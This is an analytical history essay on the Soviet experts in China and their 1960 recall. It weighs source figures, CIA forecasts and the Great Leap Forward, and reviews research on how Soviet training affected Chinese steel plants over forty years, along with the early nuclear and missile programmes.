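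The Soviet Union also supplied codified knowledge, giving China a vast quantity of blueprints for free. It passed on much of the know-how within its own borders. Over eleven years, China sent about 7,000 students to Soviet universities and institutes and another 8,000 people to train in Soviet factories.

By 1959 Chinese engineers had taken over much of the work. In February that year China and the Soviet Union agreed to build another 78 plants, with China doing some of the surveying and design and providing most of the accessory equipment. The CIA concluded that China needed fewer Soviet experts than before, but better ones. It needed senior consultants and teachers for its research institutes more than it needed welders.

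China was weakest in research. Spengler's 1975 study of Chinese science policy, *Der Abzug der sowjetischen Berater und die Neuorientierung der Wissenschaftspolitik*, cites an estimate that the Academy of Sciences had 958 fully trained researchers in 1960. That was nearly five times as many as in 1949, but still very few for so large a country. When the Academy offered 361 places for research training in 1957, it found only 268 qualified applicants.

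A central office in Beijing looked after the experts. According to Zhang, it began as a small reception office in January 1950 and became the State Bureau of Foreign Experts Affairs in 1956, with branches in the ministries and provinces. Officials met the experts regularly and translated Chinese policy documents into Russian for them. The bureau told its staff how much they could spend on presents for the experts' children.

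Unlike the oyatoi, the Soviet experts came under agreements between governments. China could complain about an individual expert, but the Soviet government could recall all of them with a single note.

Politics gradually displaced technical matters. Zhang writes that in the second half of the 1950s officials talked to the experts more and more about ideology and policy. During a campaign against waste, the bureau was supposed to explain the campaign to the experts and let them read and photograph the wall posters, but keep them out of the debates and discourage them from making suggestions.

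### How many experts there were

About 12,000 Soviet experts worked in China between 1949 and 1960. Published totals differ mainly because they cover different people and end on different dates. *Soviet-Chinese Relations, 1945–1970*, a Soviet official history, quotes a 1959 statement in which the premier, Zhou Enlai, wrote of more than 10,800 specialists in economics, culture and education. Zhang's total of 12,155 runs to June 1960 and appears to include military experts, whom Zhou did not mention.

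The website on the Common Program gives a total of 16,000 Soviet and East European advisers, which looks too high because the CIA reports only about 1,500 East Europeans by October 1959. Zhang's total is easier to believe because the Chinese government gave the Soviet experts 11,725 friendship medals and seems to have given one to nearly every expert.

Far fewer experts were in China at any one time. The Wilson Center's *The Secret Negotiations of N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958* puts the number at 2,419 in 1958. On 18 July 1960, the Soviet leader Khrushchev told East Germany's ruling party that about 1,500 were there (*Letter, Khrushchev to the Central Committee of The Socialist Unity Party*). In February 1964, the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee wrote to its Soviet counterpart that the Soviet Union had withdrawn 1,390.

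| Source | Who and when | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou Enlai, in *Soviet-Chinese Relations, 1945–1970* | Soviet specialists in economics, culture and education, up to 1959 | over 10,800 |
| CIA, citing Zhou | Soviet experts, up to October 1959 | about 11,000 |
| Zhang | Soviet experts, up to June 1960 | 12,155 |
| *The Common Program of the People's Republic of China 1949-1954* | Soviet and East European advisers, 1949–60 | 16,000 |
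| Wilson Center | Soviet experts in China in 1958 | 2,419 |
| Khrushchev | Soviet experts in China in July 1960 | about 1,500 |
| Central Committee of the CPC | Soviet experts withdrawn in summer 1960 | 1,390 |
| Zhang | Soviet experts in China at the end of 1960 | 418 |

The last two figures are hard to reconcile. The Chinese party wrote that Moscow had withdrawn all its experts within a month, but Zhang finds 418 still in China at the end of the year. Some of the 1,390 may have left late, or the Chinese party may have omitted some groups from its count. An earlier CIA report, *Economic Relations in the Sino-Soviet Alliance* (1960), also found Soviet experts still in essential posts that autumn. By about 1962, only eight experts from any socialist country remained.

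The number of Soviet experts in China had already dropped by about 40 per cent between 1958 and the recall. China was therefore already becoming less dependent on them, although it had not set a date for managing without them.

### The recall

In 1957 Mao told Edgar Faure, a former French prime minister, that China would be helpless without Soviet experts and machines, but that the experts would go home once their work was done. The Soviet Union recalled them in 1960, leaving much of that work unfinished.

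The Soviet Embassy in Beijing (1960) announced the recall in a confidential note dated 18 July. According to the note, the Soviet government had twice offered to take its experts back. The first offer came at the end of 1956 and the beginning of 1957, when it told China and its other allies that they had trained enough people of their own. Most of the other governments accepted, but China asked to keep its experts. In August 1958 Chinese leaders complained about some of the experts, and Moscow again offered to withdraw them. China again asked to keep them.

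The note then explained why Moscow would no longer wait for China to agree:

- Chinese officials were trying to turn the experts against their own government. They pressed on them a Russian-language collection of articles, *Long Live Leninism*, that attacked Soviet views. On 19 May the office director of an electrical research institute in Guangzhou had proposed a discussion of it.
- Chinese managers ignored the experts' advice and in some cases had made a show of burning their written recommendations.
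- Some experts believed that the Chinese were spying on them.
- The experts had lost the trust they needed to do their work, and had asked to go home.

Khrushchev gave much the same reasons in a letter to the East Germans, written the same day and also secret. He added that the Chinese had rejected the experts' advice as outdated and conservative.

The Chinese Communist Party published its account in 1963 and repeated it in the letter of February 1964. It said that China had always welcomed and respected the experts and had asked Moscow to reconsider, but that Moscow had withdrawn 1,390 of them from more than 250 enterprises and institutions. It said Moscow had also cancelled 343 contracts and supplementary contracts concerning experts, and 257 scientific and technical projects. The party accused the Soviet leaders of using the experts to put political pressure on China and of choosing a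 time when the country was suffering natural disasters.

The two sides gave different dates. According to Taiwan Today, the *People's Daily* in 1963 dated the Soviet notice to 16 July and put the number of experts at 1,300 or more.

The Soviet and Chinese governments did agree that China had wanted the experts to stay. This is probably the most reliable point in either account, since it meant admitting that the Soviets had left against China's wishes and that China still needed help.

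There is also good evidence that the Chinese often ignored technical advice. *Soviet-Chinese Relations* blames Mao for nearly everything, but it names experts and dates their complaints. In February 1959 A. S. Pestovskiy, who installed power equipment, told a conference that Chinese managers were overloading machines and breaking the rules on water levels in boilers. That September N. P. Zgonnik wrote to a deputy minister that neither of two factories could show him an electrical insulator without open pores. The Soviet embassy had already sent the Chinese formal notes about defence plants, a steelworks and two machinery works.

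It is much harder to establish that Moscow recalled the experts for their own sake. Mistreatment could explain why some of them wanted to leave, but not why Moscow withdrew people from hundreds of workplaces at once or cancelled research projects. The CIA presumed that the Soviet leaders wanted to remind China how much it still depended on them. The note contains longer complaints about Chinese politics than about Chinese engineering, which makes a political motive more likely.

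If the note's account of the earlier offers is accurate, China had more than three years' warning. The 1964 letter does not mention the offers in its discussion of the experts. By turning the offers down, China kept valuable help for longer but gave up the chance to negotiate a gradual withdrawal. A Meiji ministry that still needed an adviser could renew his contract for a year, whereas China could only ask the Soviet government to reconsider.

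### What the CIA expected the loss to cost

While the experts were still leaving, the CIA estimated how much Soviet help had contributed to China's industrial growth. It calculated that Chinese heavy industry had grown by about 31 per cent a year between 1952 and 1959, and assumed that half of the total increase was due to machinery and technical aid from the Soviet Union and its allies. On that assumption, growth without the aid would have been about 21 per cent a year. The result depends heavily on the assumption, which the CIA based on trade and investment figures and described as conservative.

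For the years up to 1965, the CIA compared continued help with a complete loss of it. With help, it expected large modern mills to raise their steel output from 12 million to 28 million tonnes. Without help, it thought China could build about half of the extra capacity, which would bring output to 20 million tonnes. For electricity, it took the planned generating capacity of 46 million kilowatts and subtracted the 11 million that China had meant to import, which left 35 million. Using steel and electricity as a guide to industry as a whole, it estimated that industrial output would grow by 10 per cent a year without help and by 16 per cent with it.

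The table compares these forecasts with the official statistics China published later. The industrial output forecasts and results use different measures, so that comparison is only rough.

| | 1960, CIA estimate | 1965 forecast with help | 1965 forecast without help | 1965 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel (million tonnes) | 12 | 28 | 20 | 12.2 |
| Electricity (billion kilowatt-hours) | 58 | 195 | 150 | 67.6 |
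| Industrial output (1960 = 100) | 100 | 212 | 158 | about 85 |

In 1965 China made no more steel than the CIA thought its large mills alone had made in 1960. The CIA had expected the loss of Soviet help to reduce annual steel output by 8 million tonnes by 1965, but actual output was almost 8 million tonnes below even that forecast. It had expected the loss to reduce electricity output by 45 billion kilowatt-hours, and actual output was 82 billion below that forecast.

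The forecasts therefore do not measure the damage from the recall. They assumed that China would lose equipment, blueprints and spare parts as well as experts, but some trade with the Soviet Union continued. They also assumed that China would keep industrialising rapidly. The CIA even revised its estimate of growth with Soviet help, from about 14 per cent a year in October 1960 to 16 per cent by January.

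The CIA's forecasts for individual industries were more useful. It expected little trouble in coal, basic industrial chemicals, tractors and trucks, because China no longer needed much help with them. It thought that steel and electricity would expand more slowly, and that nitrogen fertiliser and most military industries would reach only a fraction of their targets. The CIA regarded China as strongly dependent on the Soviet bloc only for what it could not get elsewhere. That included military and nuclear technology, but not oil products or heavy machine tools.

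### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise within a few years by mobilising mass labour. The party combined farms into huge communes, and peasants made iron in backyard furnaces. In 1956 planners had hoped to produce 10.5 to 12 million tonnes of steel a year by 1962, but in August 1958 party leaders decided to produce 10 million tonnes that year.

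Local officials reported impossibly large harvests, and the state took grain that the villages could not spare. The famine that followed killed tens of millions of people, and it began well before the Soviet experts left. According to statistics China later published, the grain harvest fell from about 200 million tonnes in 1958 to 170 million in 1959 and 144 million in 1960. The experts worked mostly in industry, and it is hard to see how their departure in the summer of 1960 could have caused a food shortage that was already severe.

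The timing fits better for industry, which collapsed after the recall. *Soviet-Chinese Relations, 1945–1970* reports that gross industrial output almost halved between 1959 and 1962. The book was written to make Mao look bad, but China's own later statistics show a similar fall.

The industries that relied on Soviet experts were not the ones that suffered most, which suggests that the loss of the experts did not cause most of this damage. The same history reports that output of cotton cloth fell by half, steel by 46 per cent, cement by 40 per cent and electricity by 13 per cent. China had built up its light industry, including cotton, largely by itself, whereas nearly half of its generating capacity came from the Soviet bloc. Iron ore output fell by two-thirds, although the CIA counted mining among the industries that needed little outside help.

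This comparison is limited because cloth output fell partly from a failed cotton crop, and mines cut production because the steelworks needed less ore. Power stations can keep running for years after the people who installed them have left. But the pattern fits a general economic collapse much better than a shortage of foreign engineers.

The government's response makes the effect of the recall even harder to isolate. In January 1961 the party cut back construction, and in midyear it halted industrial and transport construction, including projects that were almost finished. A half-built factory might have stood idle because its Soviet engineer had left, because the government had stopped paying for it, or both. China was also closing steelworks, so it had less need for help building new ones.

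The recall was also connected to the Great Leap, without which Moscow might not have withdrawn the experts when it did. The CIA thought that the communes had irritated the Soviets more than any other Chinese economic policy in ten years, partly because China presented them as a shortcut to communism. Many of the experts' complaints were about managers who broke technical rules to meet Great Leap targets.

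The recall certainly did some damage. The Chinese party wrote that design and research projects stopped halfway, some construction stopped, and some factories and mines in trial production missed their starting dates. This is plausible, because China had finished only about half of the large plants the Soviet Union had agreed to help with. Of the 166 agreed on between 1950 and 1956, a slightly broader count than the 156 Projects, 130 were complete by the end of 1959. Most of the 125 agreed on in 1958 and 1959 were still to come. Spengler writes that the experts also took plans and operating instructions for unfinished projects back to the Soviet Union.

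So the recall did less harm to plants that Chinese workers already knew how to run than to those that were only planned. The CIA expected the shortage of technicians to be worst in China's most advanced technology, such as nuclear weapons, where Shen and Xia report that all the Soviet specialists had left by August. National statistics cannot measure the damage, but a comparison of steel plants that had received Soviet training with plants that had not comes closer.

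### How Beijing explained the crisis

At first the Chinese government only hinted at the Soviet recall. On 30 September 1960 Zhou Enlai told foreign guests that "no difficulty, coming from whatever quarter" could cow the Chinese people. Officials began claiming that China could design nearly all its own factories and make most of their machinery. The CIA doubted this, partly because Li Fuchun had admitted in August that China still had almost nothing in many fields of science and technology.

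Once the quarrel became public in 1963, the recall became a large part of the official explanation for China's troubles. The letter of February 1964 blamed "enormous losses" on the Soviet withdrawal. It attributed the shortage of export goods to three years of extraordinary natural disasters that it said were beyond human control. Its account of the economy did not mention the Great Leap.

The party had an obvious reason to blame Moscow, since the Great Leap was its own policy and Mao's above all. In public it still maintained that the policy had been correct. The charge was also convenient because part of it was true. The experts had left suddenly, during a famine.

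The Soviet side had the opposite interest. In 1964 the journalist Bert Whyte, who had lived in China for four years and sympathised with the Soviet Union, complained that the Chinese were blaming the Soviets for their own mistakes. *Soviet-Chinese Relations* describes the crisis at length as the result of the Great Leap and does not blame the recall at all. The Soviet version is closer to the evidence on the main cause, but it leaves out the damage that Moscow did.

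By 1964 the Soviet leaders had offered to send experts again. The Chinese party refused, writing that the country had only just healed the wounds from the recall and could not trust the Soviet leaders. It offered to send Chinese experts to the Soviet Union instead, if the Soviet economy needed them. This counter-offer was presumably mocking, but a government that still expected essential industries to fail without Soviet help could hardly have refused so lightly.

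### Western plants and the English language

China had begun to look beyond the Soviet Union before 1960. In January 1956 Zhou criticised the blind copying of Soviet methods and called for better language teaching and more translation of foreign books. That year China published almost twice as many copies of books from capitalist countries as the year before, although nearly nine-tenths of the foreign titles were still Soviet.

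Spengler argues that for this reason the recall influenced the change in China's science policy but did not cause it. The system China had copied from the Soviet Union trained too few scientists and kept research too far from industry. Soviet advisers had also helped plan research without knowing what Chinese laboratories could do, and some projects needed equipment and staff China lacked. The Germans at Yawata had made a similar mistake with Japanese coal.

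The CIA thought China would find it hard to replace Soviet suppliers. New contracts would take years to produce a working factory, and the Chinese government seemed too suspicious of capitalist countries to let their technicians in. In 1960 the CIA knew of only one complete factory that China had ordered outside the Soviet bloc, a Danish cement plant. The Chinese told the Danish firm the altitude and air pressure at the site but refused to say where it was.

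China overcame its reluctance within a few years. It imported 84 sets of plant and technology from Japan, Britain, France, West Germany, Sweden, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Belgium and Austria. They covered oil, chemicals, metallurgy, mining, electronics and precision machinery. According to Zhang, imports in 1963–65 laid the foundations for making chemical fertiliser, synthetic fibres, plastics and detergents. The CIA had expected China to struggle in some of these industries without Soviet help.

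Foreign technicians came with the equipment. Between the departure of the Soviet experts and June 1966, China received 2,679 foreign experts, of whom 1,858 worked in the economy and the rest in culture and education. About 87 per cent came from Europe, North America and Oceania. The Foreign Trade Ministry usually settled the technicians' pay in the contract for the equipment, so they came to install a particular plant rather than advise a ministry on how to run an industry.

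China still depended on foreigners for advanced equipment, but no longer on a single government. If France had recalled its engineers, China would have lost a few projects and could have tried to buy from West Germany or Japan. Meiji Japan had been in roughly this position from the start. But China could switch suppliers only for goods that Western governments would let their companies sell, which excluded modern weapons.

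The language problem took longer to solve. Liao Chengzhi, a senior official, called the earlier restrictions on English and other Western languages a self-imposed waste of time. In 1961 China hired 45 people from capitalist countries, mainly as language teachers and translators, covering 19 languages. The next year it had 84, covering 21 languages.

The plan that made English the first foreign language in 1964 called for as many students to be learning English as Russian by 1970, and later twice as many. But a pupil who started English in 1964 would need years to learn to read engineering manuals, and in 1966 Mao began the Cultural Revolution, which turned against foreign influence and closed the schools. By 1967 China had only 304 foreign experts, and just 62 of them worked in the economy.

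## Chinese steel plants with and without Soviet training

When the Soviet Union stopped its aid in 1960, China was already running 304 steel plants that the two countries had planned together. Of these, 98 had received Soviet machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither. Giorcelli and Li (2021), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, compared the three groups over the next forty years, and revised their results in December 2025. Plants with only machines did better at first than plants with neither, but lost their advantage after about 20 years. Plants that also received training kept increasing their lead long after the Soviet trainers left.

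This comparison is the closest thing to an experiment on what survives when foreign experts leave. Usually it is hard to tell whether a factory did well because of its foreign teachers or whether the government sent them there because it was already the best factory. The two economists argue that here, luck largely decided which plants had received their teachers by 1960.

### Steel in the 156 Projects

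Steel received 45 per cent of the money for the 156 Projects, although only 20 of the 139 civilian projects were in steel. Each steel project was a cluster of about 15 plants that together employed some 47,000 workers. The plants in a cluster formally belonged to one company but had their own planning, finance and labour departments, so it is reasonable to study them separately.

Every plant was supposed to copy a particular Soviet one and to receive equipment and know-how. Soviet experts were to spend about three years at each plant. They taught engineers mathematics, physics, chemistry and planning methods. Supervisors learned statistics, quality control and how to manage workers, and technicians learned to operate the new machines.

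Soviet factories had to custom-build much of the equipment and could not keep up. China needed steel immediately, so the two governments agreed to start every plant with old Chinese equipment and replace it when the Soviet machines arrived. By 1960 the machines had reached fewer than two-thirds of the plants.

### Fires, floods and slow translators

Giorcelli and Li used Soviet archives to find out what had gone wrong. They counted 115 accidents involving equipment bound for the steel plants: 48 fires and 30 floods in Soviet factories, and 37 train derailments. Rebuilding the equipment usually took two or three years. Only one railway connected the Soviet Union and China, so a derailment also held up everything behind it.

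The experts also started 95 of their 109 planned trips to China late. In 40 cases, an accident had destroyed the machine they were supposed to learn to use before leaving. In 37, their own factories needed them for urgent work, and in 18, their translators were still learning Chinese.

China could not easily send the machines and experts that did arrive to its most promising plants. Soviet factories had built each machine to fit a copy of a particular plant. The experts had only just learned to run one type of machine, and their translators knew only the vocabulary for their project.

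Under the plan, each of the steelworks at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan was to get a copy of the blast furnace plant at the Red October works in Volgograd. As the delays grew, Chinese engineers started all three with old electric furnaces that factories in Qingdao no longer used. The Soviet Union shipped the new furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan in 1957. Soon afterwards a fire destroyed the one meant for Taiyuan, and the Soviets promised a replacement but never built it. Soviet experts reached China in 1958 and trained the workers at Baotou, but Moscow recalled them before they could go on to Tangshan.

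Gardner Clark, an economist who spent decades studying Soviet and Chinese steelmaking, described all three plants after a visit in the early 1960s.

| Plant | What it had received by 1960 | What Clark reported |
|---|---|---|
| Baotou | Soviet furnace and training | Systematic quality control throughout the plant, and high-quality steel |
| Tangshan | Soviet furnace only | A modern plant whose workers copied Soviet products "without thinking", with many flaws and enormous waste |
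| Taiyuan | Neither | A large plant that looked new from a distance but had equipment typical of the 1930s |

These are one visitor's impressions of three plants. The case for the study rests on the other 301 as well.

### Output over forty years

For each plant *i* in year *t*, the study estimates

log output*ᵢₜ* = plant*ᵢ* + year*ₜ* + β*ₖ* × machines*ᵢ* + γ*ₖ* × training*ᵢ* + error*ᵢₜ*

Here *k* is the number of years since the plant received its Soviet transfer, or should have received it. "Machines" equals 1 for the 189 plants that got Soviet machines and 0 for the rest. "Training" equals 1 for the 98 that also got training. The plant term removes permanent differences between plants, such as size, and the year term removes anything that affected all plants equally in a given year.

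β*ₖ* measures how far the machine-only plants were ahead of those that received nothing, in log output, and γ*ₖ* measures how far the trained plants were ahead of the machine-only ones. After 20 years γ is 0.175, so the trained plants made about 19 per cent more steel than the machine-only plants.

The table converts the estimates for selected years. The last column adds β and γ before converting them.

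| Years after the transfer | Machines only, compared with neither | Machines and training, compared with machines only | Machines and training, compared with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +4% | +8% | +12% |
| 5 | +9% | +9% | +19% |
| 10 | +11% | +10% | +22% |
| 15 | +11% | +12% | +24% |
| 20 | +6% (could be chance) | +19% | +26% |
| 30 | +1% (could be chance) | +34% | +36% |
| 40 | +1% (could be chance) | +49% | +50% |

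On their own, the machines raised output by about 11 per cent from the sixth year to the sixteenth, and then the advantage shrank. Giorcelli and Li assume that an average machine lasted 20 years, so the benefit lasted about as long as the machines.

The trained plants were only 8 to 13 per cent ahead of the machine-only plants for most of the first 17 years. More than half of their eventual lead came later, mainly in the 1980s and 1990s, when China was opening to trade and giving its factories more freedom. Training seems to have helped more once the plants had more opportunities to use it.

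Productivity followed much the same path. The study measures it as the output that a plant's workers, equipment, coke and iron do not account for. After 40 years it was 46 per cent higher in the trained plants than in the machine-only ones. The two groups used similar numbers of workers and amounts of coke and iron, so the trained plants made more steel from about the same materials.

These estimates give a rough idea of what China lost when the Soviet experts were recalled in 1960. If the experts had stayed long enough to train staff at the 91 machine-only plants, those plants might have made about 19 per cent more steel after 20 years and nearly 50 per cent more after 40. The loss was in growth, since even the plants that received nothing from the Soviet Union kept their output roughly steady. All 304 plants were still operating in 2000, but their survival alone is weak evidence that they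 could manage, because the Chinese government hardly ever let a factory close before the 1990s.

The pattern was similar outside steel. Across all the 156 Projects, firms that had received training produced about 42 per cent more value added (the value of their output minus what they bought in) in 1985 than firms that had received only machines. Between 1998 and 2013 the difference was 52 per cent.

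The study cannot show how much training is enough, because all 98 trained plants received about the same amount. When the experts left, 89 had completed the 36-month programme and the other nine had received 32 to 35 months. Leaving out those nine did not change the results. No plant got training without also getting new equipment, so the study measures only what training adds to new equipment.

### What the trained plants did differently

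Some of the gains came from simple routines. Soviet experts showed workers how to take regular samples of the molten iron, which cut the time to find out its chemical composition from 50 minutes to two. Workers could then correct a bad batch while making it. They also learned to inspect the machines at the end of each shift and hand them over in good condition.

After 20 years, the plants that had received Soviet training scrapped about 16 per cent less steel than those that had received only machines, and their customers rejected less steel. The trained plants also did more planned maintenance, had fewer unexpected breakdowns and used less coke per tonne of iron.

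These habits help explain the early lead, but not why it lasted after the Soviet machines were out of date. The more important evidence on that question concerns two technologies that spread around the world after most of the Soviet equipment had been designed. The basic oxygen process turns molten iron into steel by blowing oxygen through it to remove carbon. Continuous casting turns molten steel directly into long slabs, so workers no longer have to pour it into separate moulds.

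After 20 years, the plants with Soviet training were 65 percentage points more likely to use the oxygen process than the plants that had received only Soviet machines, and 78 points more likely to use continuous casting. The machine-only plants were no more likely to use either method than plants that had received nothing from the Soviet Union. Workers who had only learned to copy a Soviet product, like those Clark saw at Tangshan, were poorly prepared to choose what should replace it.

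The trained plants could probably afford these changes. The 304 plants kept between 7 and 16 per cent of their profits, or about 8 to 18 million yuan a year on average. According to records from the Anshan steelworks, developing and introducing the oxygen process cost 26 million yuan, and building a continuous caster cost 44 million. A plant could therefore save enough for either within about six years. The machine-only plants kept a similar share of their profits but did not make the same changes, which suggests that money was not the main obstacle.

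The trained plants also opened schools for technicians and ran courses for their own engineers, which was especially valuable during the Cultural Revolution, when most advanced education in China stopped. The Soviet training had partly covered how to set up research laboratories inside the plants, so the experts left behind people who could train the next generation and improve on the original designs. The machine-only plants had some of the blueprints, but nobody there had learned from the people who used them.

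### Exports and neighbouring firms

After 1978 the trained plants exported about 34 per cent more steel to Western countries than the machine-only plants, and made 32 per cent more steel that met international standards. They bought about 20 per cent more Western equipment to use alongside their own machines, but less to replace those machines (about 15 per cent less in the paper's results table, 17 per cent in its text).

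Giorcelli and Li also studied 684 other plants in the clusters, which were never meant to receive Soviet machines or training. Some supplied the 304 steel plants or bought from them. Those that traded with trained plants produced about 20 per cent more than those that traded with plants that had received only machines, and were 19 per cent more productive. One reason may be that the trained plants ran courses for their neighbours' engineers too.

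By contrast, firms linked to the machine-only plants produced 10 per cent more than firms linked to plants with neither, but they were not measurably more productive. They seem to have gained business from the machine-only plants without learning much from them.

The paper also notes that in 2022 five of the world's ten largest steel producers came from clusters that had received Soviet training, while Tangshan did not rank among China's leading companies. This comparison is much weaker than the rest because mergers created several of today's largest Chinese steel companies. Baowu combines Wuhan, which had Soviet training, with Baosteel, which China built in Shanghai from 1978 with Japanese help. HBIS includes Tangshan's main steelworks.

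### Whether the best plants came first

The results would be misleading if Soviet or Chinese officials had sent the experts to the plants that were going to do best anyway. One reason to suspect they did is that Anshan, Wuhan and Baotou, three of the most important steelworks in China, got new Soviet blast furnaces before some Soviet factories had them.

The three groups were nevertheless very similar in the year before their transfers were due. They had almost the same average output, productivity and numbers of workers and engineers, and they were expecting equipment of about the same value at about the same time. They were equally close to coal, railways and the coast. Old Japanese factories made up only 8 to 12 per cent of each group, and the results barely changed when Giorcelli and Li left out all of Manchuria, including Anshan.

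They also checked whether the government favoured the trained plants after 1960 with more loans, easier production targets or better-connected local officials, and found no such differences. The Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution do not seem to have affected one group more than the other either.

A stricter test used only the differences caused by recorded accidents and delays. Planners could favour particular plants, but they could not control events such as train derailments. In this test, the trained plants' lead was 47 per cent after 40 years, very close to the main estimate.

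Most of the variation in which plants received machines and training must have had causes other than these accidents. An accident lowered a plant's chance of receiving its machines by about 17 percentage points, and a delay to its experts lowered its chance of training by 18. Soviet factories had more orders than they could fill and had to choose which to finish first, and a capable Chinese manager may have been better at pressing for delivery. The plants' similar starting points make this less worrying but don't rule it out, since good management might not have made a visible difference while every plant was using old equipment.

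### Whether the figures are reliable

Managers in a planned economy have a strong reason to exaggerate their output, because the government rewards them for meeting targets. The study uses annual reports that China's Steel Association compiled for officials, rather than the published national statistics. The reports cover all 1,410 steel plants in the country from 1949 to 2000. The plants delivered most of their steel to other state firms, which could notice if some was missing.

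Giorcelli and Li compared the reports from 98 plants with the plants' own records of daily operations, and the figures never differed by more than 1 per cent. This makes copying errors unlikely, but a manager who lied to the Association could have kept matching records. Clark's own estimates of what the equipment could produce also fit the reports, but he needed the government's help to visit and probably saw some of the same data.

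Exaggeration would distort the comparison only if the trained plants exaggerated more than the others. After the split with Moscow, Chinese officials had little reason to make Soviet training look good. It is also harder to fake the adoption of new technology than to inflate a tonnage figure, and the adoption records come partly from government ministries rather than the Association.

One table in the paper gives the average plant's output before the transfer as about 602 million tonnes of steel. All of China made only 12.2 million tonnes in 1965, so the unit must be wrong. This would not affect the percentages, because the plant term in the equation absorbs any error that multiplies every figure by the same amount.

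A more serious puzzle is where the figures for the years before the transfers came from. The main results use 13,984 observations, exactly 46 for each plant, covering the five years before the transfer, the year itself and the 40 years after it. Yet the average steel project began only in 1955, and Soviet deliveries stopped in 1960, so many of the plants cannot have been making steel for five years before their machines arrived. The claim that the three groups were on the same path before the transfers depends on the figures for those years.

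The archives are also restricted, so few other researchers can check the data. The broad finding is still credible because the results for output, waste, new technology and exports all support it, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

### How isolated China was

Giorcelli and Li write that a Western embargo, which lasted until at least 1978, forced China to rely almost entirely on its own resources for about 20 years, with Albania as its only foreign partner. If so, the trained plants must have modernised with almost no outside help.

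China was much less open than it became after 1978, but its imports of Western plants contradict the claim that it was isolated. Some of the plants it bought from Western Europe and Japan in the early 1960s were for metallurgy. The United States ended its general embargo in 1971, and in 1974 China ordered modern rolling mills from Japan and West Germany for Wuhan, one of the Soviet-trained clusters.

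The study's data also start before 1978. Its records of imported equipment go back to 1970, and its table on trade "after 1978" uses 30 years of data for each plant, which must include most of the 1970s. Neither covers the 1960s.

The comparison between the three groups does not depend on isolation, since all were in the same country. It would be unreliable only if Western equipment had gone mainly to the trained plants before 1978, which may have happened at Wuhan. Even then, the training could have been part of the reason the equipment went there, because a plant with good engineers was a sensible place to put an expensive foreign mill. But the new processes are weaker evidence that trained workers could modernise a plant on their own.

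### What happened to the host counties

*Industrial clusters in the long run* (Heblich, Seror and colleagues, 2026) reached a much gloomier conclusion about the places around the plants. It covered 149 plants that China built with Soviet help, in many industries and across 98 counties. In 1982 the host counties were 80 per cent more productive than similar counties without such plants, but by 2010 they were 20 per cent less productive.

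To find similar counties, they used the planners' own criteria, such as access to markets and natural resources. They then made use of the planners' fear of air raids. After the Korean War, Chinese generals wanted the new factories out of reach of American bombers, so some suitable counties missed out because they were too close to an enemy airbase. The location of those airbases in the 1950s should have had little to do with the counties' prospects fifty years later.

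The big plants remained productive and innovative, but many other firms in the same county had come to specialise in supplying the plant or using its products, and had little reason to innovate. Few new industries grew up nearby, and some people who might have started businesses there left to start them elsewhere.

Giorcelli and Li find that suppliers and customers of trained plants did well, while Heblich and colleagues find that firms linked to the big plants were unproductive. Both findings can be true because the studies use different comparisons. A supplier to Baotou could do better than a supplier to Tangshan and still do worse than a similar firm in a county with no Soviet plant.

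The decline of the host counties does not contradict the finding that training outlasts equipment. Workers with Soviet training could run and modernise their plants without the Soviet experts, but the surrounding firms still became too dependent on those plants.

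## China's nuclear weapons and military aircraft after the Soviet experts left

When the Soviet experts left in 1960, China's steel plants could fall back on old equipment. The people building its nuclear weapons and jet fighters had much less to fall back on, because Western governments would not sell either to China. China still tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, less than two years after the date the CIA had forecast on the assumption that Soviet help would continue. But fighter production nearly stopped for more than three years, and around 2000 the Chinese air force still flew almost only Soviet designs from the 1950s.

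### The promises of 1957

Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, trace the Chinese bomb to a meeting of party leaders on 15 January 1955. In October 1954 Khrushchev had tried to talk Mao out of a nuclear programme, arguing that China needed the money for its economy and that Soviet weapons already protected it. Mao told the January meeting that China must succeed now that it had Soviet help, but that it could also succeed alone. The Soviet Union was then offering help only with peaceful research. It built a research reactor and a cyclotron (a machine for physics experiments) near Beijing and trained Chinese scientists to use them.

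Khrushchev changed his mind in 1957. In June his rivals in Moscow tried to remove him, and Mao quickly backed him. On 15 October the Soviet Union agreed to help China make nuclear weapons, which Shen and Xia argue was Khrushchev's way of repaying Mao. It promised a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for plants to make the bomb's material, and sample missiles. In September 1958 the two governments agreed to finish the projects in 1959 or 1960.

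According to Russian sources, 640 Soviet specialists worked in the programme, but a former Chinese vice-minister remembered more than 1,000 in the nuclear ministry alone. In June 1958, according to the Nuclear Museum, a delegation led by the weapons designer E. A. Negin came to Beijing to explain to Chinese scientists how to make a bomb. Moscow let each visitor lecture only on the part of a 1951 Soviet design that he had worked on, and Soviet leaders turned down a proposal to share a newer design.

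The Soviet Union also sent China R-2 missiles, which its own army had already retired. Qian Xuesen, the head of Chinese missile research, told the soldiers that the R-2 was not advanced, but "for us, it is a teaching tool." Soviet instructors taught the first Chinese trainees one to one for three months, and the Chinese then organised the courses themselves. About 1,357 people had learned to handle the missiles by late July 1958. But Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of advanced weapons, complained that the Soviets meant to stay well ahead and wanted China to copy outdated equipment.

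### The refusal of 1959

In the summer of 1958 Chinese guns bombarded Jinmen, an island held by the rival government on Taiwan. China had not consulted the Soviet Union, which then felt obliged to promise publicly to protect its ally. During the fighting an American-made missile landed in China without exploding. The Soviets asked for it, and the Chinese stalled for months before handing it over without its most valuable part. Khrushchev began to regret the 1957 agreement.

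He cancelled it only after a series of delays. Soviet officials first asked the Chinese to build a special storeroom for the model bomb, then found fault with its security, and then approved the storeroom but sent nothing. According to a later account in a Russian magazine, the model and its papers sat in guarded railway wagons for about six months while everyone waited for an order.

The Soviet Central Committee refused in its *Letter to the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (1959), dated 20 June. The Soviet leaders explained that they were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in Geneva, and that the West might abandon the talks if it found out about the model. They offered to reconsider in two years, and argued that the delay would do no harm because China would need at least that long to make the material for a bomb.

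In July Zhou Enlai told the heads of the nuclear ministry that China would start over on its own and would allow eight years. The ministry planned to make a breakthrough in three years, master the technology in five and have bombs in stock in eight. China later gave its first bomb the code name 596, after the year and month of the Soviet letter.

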